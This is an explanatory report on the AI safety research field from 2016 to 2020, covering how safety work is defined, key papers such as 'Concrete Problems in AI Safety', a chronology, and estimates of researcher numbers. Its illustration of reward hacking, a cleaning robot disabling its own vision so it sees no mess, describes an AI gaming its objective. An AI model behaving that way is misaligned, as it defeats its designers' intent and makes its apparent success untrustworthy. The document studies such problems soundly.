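# The AI safety research field from 2016 to 2020: its researchers, funding and recruitment compared with AI capabilities work

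## What the AI safety field was in 2016

AI safety is research that aims to prevent serious harm from artificial intelligence (AI) systems. In 2014, two small institutes, one in California and one at Oxford, did almost all of the work that people called AI safety. By the end of 2020, the field had university centres, teams inside leading AI companies, a large philanthropic funder and training programmes, but it was still small compared with the effort to make AI systems more powerful.

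How small the field was depends on how AI safety is defined. Under the simplest definition, a project counts as AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) call this the Safety Conception in *What Is AI Safety?* and find it in tension with how the field's own researchers and organisations think and talk. Most headcounts for 2016 to 2020 used a narrower definition, which covers work that aims to reduce existential risk from advanced AI, meaning the risk of human extinction or a comparable, permanent catastrophe. Explicit safety work is done by people who say they aim to reduce this risk. Adjacent work, such as making systems robust or proving that software meets its specification, may also help but is done for other reasons.

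AI alignment is the part of AI safety concerned with making AI systems pursue what their designers or users intend. *Potential Risks from Advanced AI* (Dewey, 2017) separates misalignment risks, which depend on whether AI systems will reliably do what people want, from strategic risks, which depend on how influential actors will respond to advanced AI. Misalignment risks call mainly for technical research on the systems themselves, and strategic risks mainly for non-technical work on strategy, policy and governance. Capabilities research aims mainly to make AI systems able to do more, or to do it better or more cheaply. Researchers disagree about where it ends and safety research begins.

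Many counts use full-time equivalents (FTE) because people in company laboratories often divide their time. Two half-time researchers make one FTE. Much of the field's early money and staff came from effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to find and fund the most effective ways of doing good. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a foundation with close ties to EA, became the field's largest philanthropic funder in these years. Dewey ran its AI risk programme.

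### Two institutes in 2014

According to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and two others founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in July 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) followed in 2005. AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017), a survey of the field's budgets, reports that effort in 2014 was split roughly evenly between FHI's studies of humanity's long-run prospects and MIRI's technical research. MIRI used mathematics and formal logic and gave little attention to deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, which was behind most of the recent progress in AI.

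The field had very few researchers. MIRI's *2014 review* (2015) records that MIRI hired two full-time research fellows, Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares, in April 2014 and held one research workshop that year. MIRI's *An Astounding Year* (July 2015) still described its researchers as "a small research team of three".

Both institutes were also distant from mainstream computer science. When Open Philanthropy first looked into the subject, it tried to find out why computer scientists had responded so little to the arguments. Its 2015 cause report, *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, found that these risks had received limited mainstream attention before January of that year. In May 2016 Holden Karnofsky, who led the foundation, observed in a post with nearly the same title that most of the organisations had links to effective altruism and that few of their people had substantial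 experience in machine learning.

### A book and an open letter

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at FHI, published *Superintelligence* in the summer of 2014. He argued that once machines match people at most intellectual work, they might quite quickly become far more capable. The result could be one extremely powerful agent, which could cause human extinction if its objective did not fit human interests. In his best-known illustration, designers give an AI that manages a factory the badly chosen goal of making as many paperclips as possible, and it pursues exactly that goal by converting the Earth into paperclips.

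Open Philanthropy found this plausible but listed ways it could fail. AI tools that answer questions without acting on the world might arrive well before agents do, which would change what people have to prepare for. Progress through the human range might also be slow, as it was in chess, where programs took decades to go from the level of the top few tens of thousands of players to beating everyone. Oren Etzioni, an AI researcher, attacked Bostrom's book in September 2016, using a survey of his colleagues to counter Bostrom's own survey data. Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, and Allan Dafoe replied that the book's case rested on an explanation of how superintelligence could do harm and on the value of starting early, not on superintelligence being near.

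In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a new non-profit, brought AI researchers together in Puerto Rico. An open letter followed and gathered more than 8,000 signatures. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016), the paper behind the letter, called for four kinds of computer science research. Verification means proving that a system meets its formal requirements, and validity means checking that those requirements are the right ones. For example, a robot vacuum cleaner told to clean up as much dirt as possible could follow its instructions by repeatedly dumping its dirt on the floor and cleaning it up again. Security keeps intruders from manipulating the system, and control lets people correct it while it is running. Russell and colleagues compared research on the long-term risks to home insurance, which is worth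 buying even when a fire is unlikely.

The 8,000 signatures do not show how large the field was, because the same paper also covered unemployment, liability for self-driving cars and autonomous weapons, and a person could sign without thinking of superintelligence. Open Philanthropy said it did not know how many signatories meant to endorse research on losing control of advanced AI. Grant applications are better evidence of willingness to do the work. Elon Musk gave FLI $10 million to distribute, and FLI received about 300 applications. MIRI's *2015 in review* (2016) credits the book and the conference with a rise in interest that encouraged MIRI to speed up its plans for a larger research team.

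### "Concrete Problems in AI Safety"

The letter's list of topics was long and general. In June 2016 six researchers from Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley offered something narrower. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, wrote about accidents, by which they meant harmful behaviour that nobody intended and that arises from poor design. They set out five problems and illustrated each with an imaginary office-cleaning robot:

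- *Avoiding negative side effects.* The robot knocks over a vase because that is the quickest way across the room.
- *Avoiding reward hacking.* The robot earns reward when there is no mess, so it disables its own vision and finds none.
- *Scalable oversight.* The robot should throw away sweet wrappers and keep lost phones, but it cannot ask a person about every object.
- *Safe exploration.* The robot experiments with ways of mopping and must not try a wet mop on an electrical socket.
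- *Robustness to distributional shift.* The robot learned its methods in one kind of building, and they may be dangerous in another.

Side effects and reward hacking arise when the designer specifies the wrong objective. Scalable oversight deals with cases where the designer has the right objective but evaluating it often is impractical. Safe exploration and distributional shift concern harm that results from how a system learns, even when its objective is correct.

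"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" discusses side effects in terms of specific design choices that a researcher can code and test. One might penalise the robot for changing its surroundings by subtracting from its reward a term that grows with d(sᵢ, s₀), the distance between the present state of the room and its state at the start. But a robot with that penalty would resist every change, including changes that other people make. A better baseline is the state that would have followed had the robot done nothing, though this also fails in some cases, since a robot carrying a heavy box can cause harm if it suddenly does nothing. Much also depends on how the program represents the room, because a spinning fan may register as a constant feature or as constant change.

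Machine-learning researchers could work on such problems with the tools they already had, and without first accepting Bostrom's argument. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", by Amodei and colleagues, stated them in terms of supervised learning, in which a system learns from labelled examples, and reinforcement learning, in which it learns by trial and reward. It also proposed experiments, such as training a speech recogniser on a standard dataset and requiring that its confidence stay accurate on noisy or accented speech. Distributional shift and safe exploration already had a sizeable literature, while side effects and reward hacking had much less. The paper said that talk of extreme scenarios could become needlessly speculative, and it contrasted its empirical approach with the more philosophical work at MIRI.

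This widened the field and made its boundary harder to define, because a person could now work on distributional shift as a safety problem while a colleague did nearly the same research without calling it safety. *AI Safety Gridworlds*, which DeepMind released in November 2017, turned several of the five problems into small test environments. Two standard learning algorithms became quite good at collecting the reward they observed, but failed where that reward differed from what the designer wanted. This was unsurprising, since neither had any mechanism for detecting the difference.

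### The first safety staff in the laboratories

Company laboratories began hiring for safety work in 2016. AI Impacts estimated that MIRI was still the largest research group at the end of that year, with seven research fellows. DeepMind, the London laboratory that Google had bought in 2014, probably had three to four full-time equivalents (FTE) on technical safety, most of whom had just joined. The estimate for OpenAI, founded as a non-profit in December 2015, and for Google Brain was 0.5 to 1.5 FTE. These figures came from conversations and hearsay about hiring, and DeepMind had not confirmed its figure.

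They also overstate how many people were new. Several key researchers had moved to DeepMind and OpenAI from MIRI, FHI and FLI, so part of the growth in industry left fewer researchers elsewhere. It is clearer that safety work had spread to more organisations. AI Impacts found more than 50 with an explicit safety programme in 2016, after FLI's grants had started many small technical projects.

### Chronology, 2016 to 2020

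Most of these dates come from Timelines Wiki, which misdates *AI Safety Gridworlds* to March 2017. *Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield, 2020) gives the same months for the Berkeley centre, the Partnership on AI and the Asilomar conference.

- April 2016: 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation in effective altruism, publishes a profile of AI risk as a problem to work on.
- May 2016: Open Philanthropy makes AI risk a major priority for the year.
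- June 2016: Amodei and colleagues publish *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*.
- August 2016: The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) opens at Berkeley under Stuart Russell.
- September 2016: The Partnership on AI, a body of companies and non-profits, launches.
- December 2016: The first yearly review of AI safety research and charities appears on the Effective Altruism Forum.
- January 2017: FLI's conference at Asilomar, California, produces 23 principles for AI research.
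- March 2017: Open Philanthropy grants OpenAI $30 million.
- October 2017: Work begins on AI Watch, a database of people and organisations in AI safety.
- November 2017: DeepMind releases *AI Safety Gridworlds*.
- April 2018: The first AI Safety Camp, a training programme, meets in Gran Canaria.
- May 2018: Open Philanthropy announces its first seven AI Fellows.
- October 2018: The Alignment Forum, a website for alignment research, leaves its trial phase.
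- November 2018: MIRI announces that it will keep most of its research private by default.
- January 2019: The Center for Security and Emerging Technology starts at Georgetown University.
- February 2019: OpenAI presents its language model GPT-2 and withholds the full version for fear of misuse.
- May 2020: OpenAI presents GPT-3, a much stronger successor.
- December 2020: Dario Amodei and other safety-minded staff begin to leave OpenAI; several of them found Anthropic in 2021.

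### Who counted the field, and why

People counted AI safety researchers mostly to inform decisions about funding, staffing and careers. Open Philanthropy surveyed the field in 2015 to decide whether to study it further, and again before committing staff to it in 2016. AI Impacts' budget survey first appeared on the Centre for Effective Altruism's blog, and its stated purpose was to correct the impressions that guide what the community invests in. The yearly reviews compared charities for donors. 80,000 Hours wrote for people choosing a career. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, an academic study of the community, places career advice and web forums among the main ways its ideas spread.

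For all these readers, a low count was a reason to join. Open Philanthropy judged causes by importance, tractability and neglectedness (how few resources a problem already receives), reasoning that an extra person or dollar does more good where there are few. The people who did the counting mostly believed in the cause already. AI Impacts counted projects that described themselves as AI safety, or that people in the field pointed out, and left out anyone who worked on verification or transparency for other reasons. This rule is defensible, but it gives a lower count than a broader one would.

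This is a reason to check the counts but not to dismiss them, because the same people had something to lose from a wrong figure and often published their doubts. Karnofsky admitted that the case for AI safety being neglected left "plenty of room for doubt", since well-funded laboratories might end up doing all the useful work, and he worried about living in an echo chamber. His staff asked 35 AI researchers to talk, seeking out sceptics in particular, and had held 25 conversations by May 2016. Most of the researchers they reached had spent little time on the subject, and a few prominent researchers who were probably hostile declined to talk.

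*Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research* (Dean, Gilbert and colleagues, 2021) gives some evidence that AI safety was a small field, although its argument did not depend on any field being small. The paper compared how researchers in young subfields of AI think about society. It found that AI safety still had no conference of its own and met in workshops and panels at the large general AI conferences, whereas research on fairness in machine learning had had its own conference since 2017. One of the paper's four authors worked at CHAI, so this is not entirely an outsider's view.

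## Which work counts as safety and which as capabilities

Any count of AI safety researchers needs a rule for deciding who is one. People who study the field use three kinds of rule, based on the researcher's motive, the content of the work, or the work's effect on the balance between the safety and capabilities of AI systems. These rules often classify the same paper differently.

### Motive, content and effect

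Under the motive test, work is AI safety if the people doing it aim to reduce existential risk from advanced AI. Sebastian Farquhar applied this test to whole organisations in *Changes in funding in the AI safety field*, his 2017 budget survey for the Centre for Effective Altruism (republished by AI Impacts). He included organisations "explicitly working to reduce existential risk from machine superintelligence" and left out mainstream computer science because its relevance and budgets were much harder to assess. Dean and colleagues likewise describe a community whose members fear that AI projects are nearing a level of capability beyond their control.

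The motive test is harder to apply to a paper than to an organisation with a mission statement, because researchers do not always give their reasons. Dan Hendrycks and three colleagues wrote *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021) for academics. He and a co-author later explained that many of those readers would not have been receptive to a full discussion of existential risk. Someone judging motive from the published text alone could miss such work.

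Under the content test, work is AI safety if it deals with a safety topic, whatever the reason for doing it. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) is a data project linked to Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* uses a "very broad definition", meant to cover most topics people associate with making AI systems safe or secure. According to ETO's *How we define AI safety tools*, CSET staff refined the definition over several rounds of marking research articles as safety-focused or not. ETO then trained a classifier to imitate their judgements across the literature, and it warns that the classifier sometimes includes articles that do not belong. The main clusters in ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* include algorithmic fairness, gender bias, explainable machine learning and data poisoning (tampering with the data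 a system learns from).

A content test can also be narrow. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Existential Safety Research Definition* (2023) covers research on the most probable ways AI could cause an existential catastrophe, and on which kinds of research could make one less likely. It would include a paper arguing that the existing lists of safety problems are misguided, but not a paper on gender bias in hiring software, unless that paper made some connection to catastrophe.

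Under the effect test, work is AI safety if it improves safety more than it improves general capabilities. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) proposed this in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* as advice to researchers, not as a way to count them. By general capabilities they mean things like accuracy on typical tasks and reasoning on typical problems. A more capable model can avoid more mistakes but can also do more damage, so a method that raises a safety score by making the model smarter has not clearly reduced the risk. Hendrycks and Mazeika call the side effect of improving general capabilities a capabilities externality. They ask researchers to measure how much a method advances its safety goal and how much it improves a standard indicator of capability, such as accuracy on the ImageNet image-recognition test or scores in Atari games.

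Hendrycks and Mazeika use the example of anomaly detection, the ability to notice an input unlike anything in the training data. More accurate ordinary image classifiers also tend to be better at this, so a team could raise its anomaly-detection score just by training a better classifier. Hendrycks and Mazeika give no formula, but their test can be written in symbols. Let f(c) be the anomaly-detection score that ordinary models reach at accuracy c. A new method with score s and accuracy c improves the balance if s is greater than f(c). Under a more cautious version, c should also stay roughly where it was.

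### Adversarial robustness

An adversarial example is an input altered, often very slightly, to make a model give a wrong output. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, published by Aleksander Madry and colleagues in 2018, established adversarial training as a defence. During training, an attacking program searches for the small change to each image that most increases the network's error, and the network learns to classify the altered image correctly.

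Adversarial robustness research clearly counts as safety work when judged by its content, but mostly does not when judged by its motive, because mainstream machine learning researchers had taken up the subject for their own reasons, including the security of existing systems. Hendrycks and Mazeika rate it as highly important but among the least neglected of the twelve research problems they list.

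Adversarial training does well on the effect test. Hendrycks and Mazeika point out that it lowers accuracy on ordinary images and makes training considerably more expensive, so it is clearly not a way to build more capable classifiers. They note that it improved the overall performance of some language models, but they regard this as a one-off gain. Its link to existential risk is less certain. They argue that a powerful AI system pursuing a flawed objective resembles an attacker searching that objective for weaknesses, so an objective that withstands attack is safer to pursue. They concede that the usual way of measuring small changes to an image may not be relevant to such objectives.

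Adversarial training passes the effect test partly because of its drawbacks, but those drawbacks also discourage people from using it, and most image classifiers in real-world use are trained without it.

### Learning from human preferences

Here the motive is clear and the effect is in doubt. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), a joint paper from OpenAI and DeepMind, Paul Christiano and colleagues trained agents without writing down the goal as a formula. A person watched pairs of short clips of an agent's behaviour and chose the better clip in each pair. A second network, the reward model, learned to predict those choices. If R(A) and R(B) are the total rewards that the model gives to clips A and B, then its estimate of the chance that a person will prefer A is

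exp R(A) / (exp R(A) + exp R(B)).

Training adjusts the reward model until its estimates fit people's choices, while the agent learns by trial and error to maximize the predicted reward.

Christiano and Dario Amodei co-wrote both this paper and "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", published the year before, and the method addresses the earlier paper's problem of scalable oversight. Harding and Kirk-Giannini explain that people can often judge an answer to a complex language task more easily than they can write a good one. Later lists of safety topics also include the method, usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Technical AI safety research taxonomy attempt 2025* (2025), by a postdoctoral researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, lists it under value learning.

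In 2022 OpenAI used human feedback to train language models to follow instructions, and trained ChatGPT in much the same way. Hendrycks and Mazeika doubt that such training clearly counts as a safety gain. When people rate summaries, answers and computer code, they prefer the work of a smarter model, so a system that learns their preferences may partly be learning to be more capable. The questionnaire that Hendrycks and Mazeika offer to researchers lists "executing clear instructions" and "helpfulness" among the goals of capabilities research. They would prefer researchers to model more lasting human values, such as moral norms and the worth of knowledge and friendship.

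This makes learning from human preferences dual-purpose work. A developer can use it to discourage harmful answers and to make a product more useful, often in the same training run. Hendrycks and Mazeika argue from examples and do not measure how much safer or more useful a given model became, so their objection shows that the effect is mixed, not that it is bad. A classification based on effects, unlike one based on motive, can also change over time. The agents in the 2017 paper played Atari games and moved simulated robots, and an observer then would have had trouble foreseeing the effect on commercial language models.

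Some researchers would defend such work by saying that certain safety problems can only be studied in more capable systems. Hendrycks and Mazeika reply that many neglected problems do not require more capable systems, and that the rest of the AI community will develop those capabilities anyway. They also dispute the claim that a well-intentioned team must race ahead of its competitors, arguing that it probably could not keep its lead and that more safety research might be a better use of its resources.

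### Interpretability and fairness

Interpretability researchers try to explain how a model turns its inputs into outputs. Older methods, often called explainable AI, might highlight the parts of a photograph that most affected a classifier's answer. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability seek a fuller causal account of the computation inside the network. Interpretability counts as safety work under any broad definition based on content, but researchers' motives vary. Some want to detect a deceptive system whose behaviour looks harmless, while others want to help a person refused a loan understand and challenge the decision.

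Hendrycks and Mazeika list interpretability, which they call transparency, as a safety problem because it could reveal deception or unexpected abilities. They want this work to avoid improving capabilities as a side effect, but it may not always do so, since someone who understands why a model fails may also be able to build a stronger one. It is therefore uncertain whether interpretability counts as safety work under the effect test.

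Algorithmic fairness research asks whether automated decisions treat groups of people unequally. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru found that commercial programs for identifying a person's gender from a photograph made the most errors on darker-skinned women. ETO counts research on such harms as safety, though they have nothing to do with extinction. Fairness is not among the twelve problems that Hendrycks and Mazeika list. Even if discrimination counts as the harm, the effect test could classify this work as either safety or capabilities, because training on more varied photographs would make such a program fairer but probably also more accurate overall.

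The table uses the existential-risk version of the motive test and a broad version of the content test.

| Work | Motive | Content | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial robustness | Mostly no | Yes | Yes for adversarial training on images |
| Learning from human preferences | Yes for the 2017 paper; mixed in later products | Yes | Doubtful when people rate general tasks |
| Interpretability | Divided | Yes | Uncertain |
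| Algorithmic fairness | No | Yes | Depends on which harms count and on the remedy |

### Where the boundary should lie

Harding and Kirk-Giannini want the field to include both fairness researchers and people worried about extinction. Their Safety Conception is a kind of motive test, under which work counts as AI safety if it is meant to prevent or reduce harm of any kind from AI systems. They defend it against two narrower ideas. The Catastrophic Conception limits AI safety mainly to catastrophic harms from future systems, and they find it in how MIRI and the Alignment Forum describe their purposes. The Engineering Conception treats AI safety as a branch of safety engineering, which identifies the hazards of an engineered system, estimates how likely they are and looks for ways to reduce them.

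Harding and Kirk-Giannini first ask whether each definition explains why the field's typical projects belong together. Most technical safety work consists of experiments on existing models, and methods such as interpretability or training on human preferences apply to small harms as well as large ones. A language model can produce both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because of what was in its training text, so the Catastrophic Conception separates problems that share a cause. The Engineering Conception leaves out theoretical work that most people in the field would include, such as arguments about whether intelligent agents would have reason to seek power.

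Harding and Kirk-Giannini also ask which definition would do most to reduce harm. If two teams run similar experiments on an existing model, and only one says that its results will help to control future systems, only that team's work counts as safety research under the Catastrophic Conception, although the two teams' evidence is much the same. Harding and Kirk-Giannini consider this gatekeeping that deprives the field of useful expertise. They conclude that AI companies should not have separate "ethics" and "safety" teams, and that funders of AI safety should be open to projects that never mention existential risk.

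Even their definition excludes some work on AI ethics. It leaves out research on who may legitimately hold power over AI systems, or on justice for people these systems have already harmed, unless the research also aims to reduce harm.

One objection is that a broader field would neglect catastrophes. Harding and Kirk-Giannini reply that work on catastrophic risk would still come first wherever it reduced more harm than the alternatives, though they suspect that it often would not reduce more. Much depends on that suspicion, because a funder who believes that extinction is by far the largest harm at stake could accept their definition and keep funding almost the same projects.

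There are also reasons to define safety narrowly. For most risks, people accept some level of reliability as good enough, but Hendrycks and Mazeika argue that no level is good enough for a catastrophe that nobody can recover from. They measure reliability in "nines": a system that succeeds with probability p has k = −log₁₀(1 − p) nines, so 99.99% reliability gives four. Each further nine divides the chance of failure by ten, which they consider very valuable even when a system is already very safe. A narrow definition also helps a donor judge how neglected a particular problem is, since ten more people working on fairness do not make the problem of controlling superintelligent systems any less neglected.

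In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) warn that tying the field to existential risk may exclude people who care about safety for other reasons, mislead the public about what safety researchers do, and provoke resistance to safety measures among those who doubt the predictions. They searched two databases of mainly peer-reviewed research, added papers by following citations from influential work, and kept 383 of 2,783 candidates. The largest group of papers dealt with noisy data and outliers rather than extinction. But the review left out the web forums where much of the writing on existential risk appears and covered unreviewed papers only in part, so some of the breadth it found is due to its choice of sources.

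### How far apart safety and ethics researchers work

The dispute also concerns which problems deserve attention now. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) summarises a complaint from each side. AI ethics researchers, who work on fairness, accountability and the present social effects of AI, object that speculation about extinction draws money and talent away from helping people whom AI systems are already harming. Safety researchers object that calls for justice or inclusion are often too vague for an engineer to build into a model.

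Roytburg and Miller measured how often safety and ethics researchers work together. They searched 102,329 papers from twelve conferences held between 2020 and 2025 for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords. In a trial on hand-labelled papers, the search found 91% of the safety papers and 80% of the ethics papers, but its false-positive rates were 41% and 56%. They therefore had a language model check the titles and abstracts of the matching papers. This left 6,442 papers, of which 2,874 matched only safety keywords, 2,959 only ethics keywords and 609 both.

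Next they built a network linking any two authors who had written a paper together, and kept the 4,564 authors with at least two papers. By their measure, 83.1% of collaborations were between authors in the same camp. They tested this figure by shuffling the safety and ethics labels among the authors and, separately, by rewiring the links while preserving how many each author had. Neither procedure could account for such strong separation.

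Other results in the paper make the divide look less severe. Roytburg and Miller stress that the best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest co-authorship chains between safety and ethics researchers, but the figure is still 52.9% when the labels are random. Most of that concentration therefore comes from a few prolific authors who link people across the whole network. Within five steps, 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs can reach each other, compared with the 21.5% expected with random labels. But only 15.0% of pairs of ethics researchers can do so, so an ethics researcher is slightly less likely to be within reach of another ethics researcher than of a safety researcher. 51% of the authors in the network count as mixed because their papers matched keywords from both lists.

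The labels are rough. The safety list includes "AI transparency" and "testing", while plain "transparency" is on the ethics list, so an author's choice of words could decide how an interpretability paper is classed. Many of the people this method classes as safety researchers would also not meet the existential-risk motive test. The data begin in 2020, so they cover only the last year of the period, though the two groups were already meeting separately by then.

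### What each test does to a count

Counting only work motivated by existential risk gives the smallest numbers. For 2020, the count is between a few dozen and a few hundred people, depending on whether it includes policy work and part-time researchers. It misses people who do useful work for other reasons or don't disclose their reasons, and it includes well-meant projects that turn out to advance capabilities.

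A broad content test gives by far the largest count, tens of thousands of articles in ETO's data, but that is still only about 2% of AI research. Publishing an article is also a much smaller commitment than a career in safety, since someone who publishes one paper on data poisoning may spend the rest of the year on something else. The effect test gives no total, because somebody would first have to measure how each method affects both safety and capabilities.

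The choice of test also affects the figure for capabilities research. Some comparisons count safety researchers by motive and treat everyone else in AI as working on capabilities. These comparisons count someone who defends image classifiers against attack for security reasons as a capabilities researcher, even though adversarial training makes those classifiers less accurate on ordinary images. This exaggerates the imbalance between the two kinds of work. A fairer comparison would count adjacent work separately and apply the same test to both sides.

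## How many people worked on AI safety

Nobody kept a register of AI safety researchers between 2016 and 2020, so people estimated the number by adding up staff lists, searching a database, counting authors or guessing. *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* (Gavin Leech, 2020) lists several estimates, ranging from 37 full-time researchers to 778 names. Most such counts apply the motive test, but they differ in whether they include part-time researchers, students, support staff and policy specialists, and in how many of the people they count were still active.

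### Staff lists

The earliest detailed figures come from Farquhar's budget survey, which AI Impacts republished, and are for the end of 2016. They add up to between 10.5 and 14 researchers at MIRI, DeepMind, OpenAI and Google Brain, depending on whether his range for OpenAI and Google Brain applies to each laboratory or to both together. The sum omits FHI, which did a little technical work, and the small university projects that had begun with FLI grants. Including a few people at FHI and some part-time academics would bring the technical total to perhaps 15 to 30.

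Farquhar gave no staff figures for strategy and policy. FHI was the only large centre for such work, and the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank, was much smaller. Most members of a new Yale group on the global politics of AI received little or no salary, so an estimate based on budgets rather than hours worked would almost entirely miss the group.

One member of the field compiled a spreadsheet of individual researchers for September 2018 and shared it in a Google group run by 80,000 Hours. It listed 37 people who focused on safety, not counting MIRI's researchers, and 38 more who spent part of their time on it. Most of the 37 had at least a PhD and were concerned with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across most intellectual tasks. MIRI had seven research fellows at the end of 2016 and nine people on its research staff page a few years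 later, so the full-time total was about 45. If the part-time researchers spent between a quarter and half of their time on safety, they added the equivalent of 10 to 19 full-time researchers, for a total of roughly 55 to 65.

Headcounts based on staff lists are too high when they treat everyone on an organisation's website as a researcher. Around the end of the period, a critic of one such headcount pointed out that it counted 40 people at MIRI, whose own page showed nine research staff. It counted 34 AI safety researchers at FHI, although FHI's AI safety group had four members and its other staff included philosophers and biosecurity specialists. It counted 41 people at CHAI, whose entire staff, including visitors and assistants, was 24. The three entries total 115 people, compared with at most 37 by the critic's figures.

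Safety researchers at company laboratories are hard to count because the laboratories rarely publish lists of who belongs to which team. One member of CHAI, who tried to count the field for 2018, doubted that even an insider could name everyone on OpenAI's safety team without help. Any total for these years therefore depends on a few people's knowledge of who had joined which laboratory.

### A database of names

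AI Watch, the database that Issa Rice started in 2017, has much wider coverage. It records positions at organisations connected with AI safety, and Rice calls a listing "mostly a sociological indication" that someone is associated with the community. A listing does not mean the person did safety research. The June 2024 version lists 363 people at OpenAI, far more than ever worked on its safety team, and it lists Paul Christiano at ten organisations.

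The dates in AI Watch cannot show how much the field grew. Rice and his contributors recorded 627 positions that began in 2016 and 876 that began in 2020. For the five years together, they recorded 3,905 arrivals and 1,503 departures, which would mean that the field gained about 2,400 people, many times what any other method allows. Departures are undercounted because 6,172 of the 9,061 positions have no end date, either because the person was still there or because nobody had entered one. Rice's team has also not yet classified how about 90% of the positions relate to AI safety, and has marked only 49 as technical research.

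Leech's figure of 778 was the raw number of people in AI Watch in 2020. He warned that many of them were inactive or worked on existential risk in general, and that the last big update had been in 2018. The database is useful for a headcount only after someone has judged how many people at each organisation do the work. Hilton (2023), in *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?*, did this for 80,000 Hours, organisation by organisation. His mean estimate was 196 FTE in technical safety in 2022, with a 90% confidence interval of 76 to 536. This method covers more organisations than the staff lists but depends just as much on the compiler's judgement.

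### Counting authors

Publications and forum posts leave a dated public record, so an author count is easier to check than a staff list. Leech found that 94 people had posted on the Alignment Forum between late 2018 and the summer of 2020. To his knowledge 37 of them worked on AI safety full-time. The others included students, hobbyists and academics with other main interests. (80,000 Hours' Google group had about 400 members at the time, but almost all of them were junior, and joining a mailing list is weaker evidence still.)

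The gap between 94 and 37 is about what one would expect on a forum where most people write rarely. Stephen McAleese, whose 2022 count of the field was one of Hilton's sources, looked at how many posts each author had published there in six months of 2022. The number of authors with x posts fell roughly as

C / x^2.3,

where C is the number who had posted once. With C at 80, about 16 people would have posted twice and six would have posted three times. Under this formula some 70% of authors post only once. The share would be lower over the longer period that Leech covered, but a large part of his 94 probably consisted of people who had written one or two posts.

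The forum count also leaves out researchers who never posted there. Someone in a company laboratory could publish papers at machine-learning conferences instead, so 37 is a minimum for the full-time field. The count could also be too low for the posters themselves, because Leech relied on what he happened to know about each person's job.

The other author count comes from the yearly reviews written for donors by someone using the name Larks, who compared each organisation's output for the year with its budget. Leech counted about 110 AI researchers in the 2019 review who had published that year, and judged that most of them belonged to effective altruism or were close to it.

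This figure overstates the number of full-time researchers because it includes co-authors who contributed to one paper and otherwise did something else. It also undercounts MIRI, which by then kept most of its research private. The overcount is probably larger, since MIRI's research staff was small and the 2019 review covered about 50 paper-length pieces of work, many of which would have had several authors. The reviews are also a poor guide to growth. Larks read more widely for the 2018 edition and covered groups missing from earlier years, so a longer list of names could come from a more thorough search rather than an increase in researchers.

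### Informed guesses

The most quoted figures are round numbers from knowledgeable people who showed no calculation. People have repeated them so often that the dates and meanings attached to them have changed.

The figure of "fewer than 100" people working directly on AI risk worldwide comes from Robert Wiblin's 2017 profile of the problem for 80,000 Hours. It covers both technical and strategy research, and it is an upper limit, so the actual number could have been 40 or 90. The figure may not be independent of Farquhar's survey, because Wiblin used the same footnote for the headcount and for his estimate that global spending would come to $9 million in 2017, which is close to the $9.09 million total that Leech quotes from Farquhar.

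Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours estimated in 2022 that AI safety had about 30 technical researchers in 2017. He gave the figure in a Twitter thread answering the claim that the field already had enough people, and put the 2022 total at about 100, in about ten groups of about ten. He later said that the thread was off the top of his head and had missed the last year of growth. He raised his 2022 figure to 300, though he suspected that this was too high. His 2017 figure is a recollection, but it is believable because Farquhar's four groups had 10.5 to 14 researchers at the end of 2016, when several people at DeepMind had only just arrived and CHAI had barely begun to hire.

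The third guess, about 50 full-time technical researchers, appeared in *The case for taking AI seriously as a threat to humanity*, an article on the news site Vox. McAleese listed it as an estimate for 2020, but it was already in a copy of the article that the blog TheWAY (2018) posted on 27 December 2018. CHAI (2018) had announced the Vox article on its website six days earlier. Vox wrote only that "it has been estimated" and gave no source.

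The date of the 50-researcher estimate affects how quickly the field appears to have grown. Growth from about 30 technical researchers in 2017 to 50 in 2020 would be slow, but reaching 50 by the end of 2018 would mean fast early growth, with two more years to grow before 2020. The earlier date also agrees with the September 2018 spreadsheet, which had about 45 full-time researchers once MIRI is added. The estimate may have come from that spreadsheet, though there is no record of a link.

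### Working backwards from 2022

McAleese tried to fill in the missing years with a model. He estimated how many technical researchers each organisation had in 2022, looked up when it began, and assumed that it had grown in a straight line from zero in its first year. If an organisation began in year f and had S researchers in 2022, its size in year t is

N(t) = S × (t − f) / (2022 − f).

OpenAI, for example, has 20 researchers in his growth table and a starting date of 2016. By 2020 four of the six years had passed, so the formula gives it 20 × 4/6, or 13.3. Applying it to every row of the table produces these figures:

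| Organisation or group | First year | 2016 | 2018 | 2020 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | 2000 | 10.9 | 12.3 | 13.6 | 15 |
| FHI | 2005 | 6.5 | 7.6 | 8.8 | 10 |
| DeepMind | 2012 | 8.0 | 12.0 | 16.0 | 20 |
| OpenAI | 2016 | 0 | 6.7 | 13.3 | 20 |
| CHAI | 2016 | 0 | 10.0 | 20.0 | 30 |
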